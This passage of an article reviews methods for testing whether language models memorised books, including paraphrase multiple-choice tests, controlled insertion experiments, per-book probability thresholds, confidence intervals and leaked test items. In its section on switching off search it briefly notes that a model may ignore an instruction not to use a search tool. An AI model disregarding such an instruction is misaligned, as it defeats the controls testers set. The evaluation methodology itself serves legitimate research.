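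The test has four steps:

1. Take about 34 passages from each book, typically of about 128 tokens.
2. Have another model, Claude 2, paraphrase each passage three times.
3. Present the four versions in all 24 possible orders, because models tend to favour certain positions, such as option A.
4. Compare the share of correct answers with the share for books published in 2023 or later.

Duarte and colleagues assembled 165 books. For the older books, ChatGPT picked the original passage from four options 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 73%. On the same books, the two models scored 31% and 39% on a modified name cloze and no more than 8% on prefix probing. Random guessing gives 25% on the four-option question and almost nothing on the other two tasks, so the raw scores aren't directly comparable, although Duarte and colleagues present the difference as a large improvement. Comparing old books with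 new ones is more informative, and for Llama 2 70B the multiple-choice test separated the two with an AUC of 0.97.

Das and colleagues left this collection out of their study because they expected it to have the same flaw as BookMIA, the source of many of its books. The flaw should matter less here, because the model compares each passage only with paraphrases of itself, but it could still matter if paraphrases of older prose are easier to spot. To check, Duarte and colleagues gave ten people 50 passages. The participants were right only 34% of the time and did better on the recent books. This result is only weakly reassuring. Some participants were not native speakers, which the researchers think may have made the older books harder, and a model may detect differences that people miss.

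Who writes the paraphrases also affects the result. Claude's AUC was 0.95 with paraphrases by an earlier version of Claude and 0.88 with paraphrases by ChatGPT, probably because a model is better at recognising its own kind of prose. The model may also have seen the original passage only in quotations. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that their older books were mostly bestsellers, which people quote and discuss widely online.

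The test is much less reliable on single passages. Ravichander and colleagues adapted it to judge 600 passages one at a time on GPT-3.5, without telling the model which book each came from, and got 58% precision and 63% recall.

### The O'Reilly books

In 2025, Rosenblat and colleagues applied DE-COP to O'Reilly books and found no sign that GPT-4o recognised the free previews better than the paywalled text. The collection had 34 books and 13,962 paragraphs, but they used only 24 to 26 of the books for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the paraphrases, and the prompt named the book and its author.

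For each model, the table's first column of figures covers books published after its training data ended, and the second shows how well the test separated older books from newer ones, using only paywalled text.

| Model | Original picked, unseen books | AUC, paywalled text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 0.54 (0.28 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 0.56 (0.28 to 0.83) |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 0.82 (0.60 to 0.96) |

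GPT-4o picked the original passage over paraphrases 78% of the time for books that were supposedly unseen. In 2024, Duarte and colleagues used ChatGPT's score of nearly 80% on *The Hobbit* to illustrate successful detection. A more capable model can apparently reach that level just by telling human prose from a paraphrase, so a raw score means little without the same model's baseline on unseen books. The test will stop working as that baseline approaches 100%, because the model will be unable to score higher on books it has seen.

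The AUC of 0.82 comes from a comparison within one model, so GPT-4o's general skill cannot explain it. Chance is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers shuffled the "seen" and "unseen" labels among the books 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the shuffles gave an AUC that high. The result also did not depend on Claude's paraphrasing style. On a smaller sample, the AUC was 0.74 with Claude's paraphrases, 0.85 with Gemma's and 0.81 with Qwen's.

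Rosenblat and colleagues also argue that changes in language over time cannot be responsible, since GPT-4o mini's training data ended in the same month and its AUC was near chance. But a less capable model might also be worse at exploiting such changes. A better check was to pretend that the training data had ended earlier. For paragraphs, these earlier dates gave AUCs between 0.53 and 0.58, while the true date gave 0.64. Some dates after the true one gave even higher AUCs, which led the researchers to discover the early drafts.

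The main weakness is that the test used only five unseen books, two of which were only partly unseen. A single author whose prose is unusually easy or hard to tell from a paraphrase could noticeably shift the result. Removing *Building Green Software*, for instance, raised the AUC for all paragraphs from 0.79 to 0.86. The team included the publisher's chief executive and received part of its funding from the O'Reilly Foundation. The researchers have released their code and numerical results, but not the text of the books.

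### Models with known training data

The cleanest control is to decide what goes into the training data. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this by training open models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They randomly assigned book passages, invented biographies and test questions to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data, and removed documents that already contained these texts. Because the assignment was random, texts that appeared 16 times do not systematically differ from texts that never appeared, so date, fame and difficulty cannot explain a gap between their scores.

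The next table shows how well standard tests of training membership, which use the model's probabilities, separated inserted texts from texts the researchers had left out. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the best AUC among four tests.

| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-known books | Invented biographies | Exam questions (MMLU) |
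|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one copy, the tests did barely better than chance. A tester who finds no trace of a little-known book in a model like this therefore learns almost nothing about whether the book was in the training data.

Memorisation also depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the corpus. For the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly every task than those trained on 100 billion. Timing had a large effect too. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they inserted them only during the last quarter, it memorised more than when they spread them throughout training.

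The 1-billion-parameter models memorised passages from popular and unpopular Project Gutenberg books about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorised the popular ones only slightly better. This fits the idea that famous books are easier to extract from other models mainly because those models' training data contain more copies of them.

The invented biographies are close to an ideal cloze test. Each lists facts such as a person's birthplace, university and email address, and the model has to choose the right one for a gap. No outside source mentions these people, so a model can only have learned the answers from the biographies. Given the rest of the biography, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens was right almost every time after 16 copies. The same model, with the same weights, did much worse when given only the person's name.

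Wei and colleagues then trained models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. These models could also supply the missing facts. With many repetitions and only the name as a cue, the larger model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies. So even when a correct answer must come from the training data, it need not come from memorised wording.

Experiments like these rule out nearly every rival explanation, but only for the models tested. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble models, and most commercial developers do not reveal how many copies of a book their training data contained. The inserted texts were also short passages, not whole novels. The Hubble results therefore help researchers see which tests work and how they fail, but don't give a base rate for *Dracula* in GPT-4o.

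### A separate threshold for each book

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (July 2026) makes the comparison with an unseen book an explicit rule. Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Books3 with books the same authors published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. For example, they paired Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, from the same series.

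As in the earlier study of whole books, they moved a window through both texts and calculated how likely the 70-billion-parameter model was to reproduce each 50-token passage exactly. A passage in the old book counted as memorised only if its probability exceeded the highest found anywhere in the new book.

Before using the new book, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, to set the threshold, they searched the web for the sources of quoted passages and removed those passages. The book repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had certainly seen, and leaving the quotations in would have set the threshold far too high.

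The thresholds ranged from 10<sup>−27</sup> to 10<sup>−21</sup>. These numbers look absurdly small, but they are products of 50 probabilities. A threshold of 10<sup>−21</sup> corresponds to an average of

(10<sup>−21</sup>)<sup>1/50</sup> ≈ 0.38

per token (a geometric mean). A model that gives every token of a passage a 38% chance is predicting well, but not astonishingly so.

By this standard, Llama had memorised more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and a little under a third of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one window passed. Raising each book's probability threshold 100,000-fold reduced the other three figures to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%, so most of the memorised text had probabilities far above the original threshold.

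Comparing the old book with a new one by the same author rules out general English and the author's style as explanations for the score, and choosing one from the same series also rules out some knowledge of the characters. The comparison doesn't rule out knowledge of the old book's plot. It also requires the model's probabilities and a suitable new book. As Cooper and colleagues point out, Arthur Conan Doyle will not write another Sherlock Holmes story, so a tester of his books would have to use other unseen mysteries and make a weaker claim.

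For large samples of text, they use a calculation that would also work for cloze scores. Take *N* comparable unseen texts, run the same test on all of them and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high as the suspect) / (*N* + 1).

If a suspect novel scores higher than all of 19 comparable unseen novels, *p* is 1/20, or 0.05. With nine unseen novels, *p* cannot be lower than 0.1, however high the suspect scores. The result is valid only if the suspect would have been equally likely to take any rank in the group had the model not seen it, which is hard to argue for *Harry Potter*.

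### How precise is one score?

Suppose a model fills in 30 of 100 missing names from a novel. The standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

and a 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors on either side, or roughly 21% to 39%. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Cooper and colleagues use for their Wikipedia results, is more exact and gives 21% to 40%.

The next control compares the interval with the book's base rate, which is the share of suitable gaps filled by the most common name. If the base rate is 28%, a score of 30% is no evidence of memory. If it is 8%, repeating the most common name cannot explain the score, though better guessing might.

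A base rate that comes from a sample has an error of its own. Suppose the same model scores 20 out of 100 on a new novel by the same author. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.061,

so the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 22 points and includes zero. With 400 passages from each book and the same scores, it would run from about 4 to 16.

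Testing more passages from the same books helps only up to a point, because books also differ from one another. To generalise about books, a tester needs many of them, even if each one has thousands of paragraphs. In the O'Reilly study, Rosenblat and colleagues found an AUC of 0.64 for GPT-4o on paywalled text, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.66, when they treated paragraphs as independent. When they averaged each book's paragraphs and resampled whole books, the AUC was 0.82, with a much wider interval from 0.60 to 0.96.

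Testing many books also produces false alarms. If a tester examines 200 unmemorised novels and flags each one whose 95% interval lies entirely above its true base rate, about five will be flagged by chance.

### Checking the positives by hand

*ANIMASK*, a role-play study from September 2026, carefully screened its stories with five tests. It needed 40 stories that could not have been in the training data of any of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so it used 20 English stories from 2026 magazines and 20 unpublished scripts for Chinese short dramas.

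Five tests on six models and 40 stories make 1,200 combinations. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, we would expect about 12 false alarms. The researchers therefore traced every positive result to its cause, and each time it was one of the innocent causes mentioned earlier. One story had names that any model could guess, so they replaced that story and ran all five tests on the new one. Repeated scene headings caused other positives, because a model could match part of the next lines just by copying the format. The technical faults disappeared when the researchers ran the test again.

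They also did not count a model's correct prediction of a script's ending as evidence of memory if the ending merely followed the conventions of its genre, so they kept those scripts.

This kind of review removes explanations that an average would not reveal, but nobody looks for hidden causes of a negative result. The researchers also had an interest in finding innocent causes of positive results, because each confirmed positive would have meant losing a story. A tester can guard against both problems by writing down in advance what counts as a false alarm and by running the same tests on a text that the models have almost certainly memorised. If the tests miss that text too, a negative result on the others is only weak evidence that the models have not memorised them.

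### Switching off search and writing fresh items

A model with web search can look up a passage to find the missing word or the title. Testers should disable the search tool, since a model may ignore an instruction not to use it, and check the record of each answer for tool calls. Each item should also go into a new conversation, because two overlapping passages can give away each other's answers. These steps rule out lookups, but they don't distinguish memorised wording from other knowledge in the weights.

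The test items can also leak into training data. Zhang and colleagues reused the name cloze items from 2023, and researchers have posted such items online, sometimes with the answers. A later model may have trained on them and could then fill in a name because it remembers the test rather than the novel. Wei and colleagues found that a single copy of a question in 100 billion tokens raised accuracy on three of their benchmarks.

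Testers can control for leaked items by writing new ones from passages that earlier tests did not use. If a model does much better on the published items than on equally difficult new ones from the same book, leaked items are a likely reason. Rewording the old items is not enough, because a reworded item could push a score down as well as up. On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Wei and colleagues put some questions into the training data in one format and tested them in another, and the models did worse on them than on questions left out of training. New items also stop being new once a tester publishes them, and perhaps once the tester sends them to a company that trains on its users' queries.
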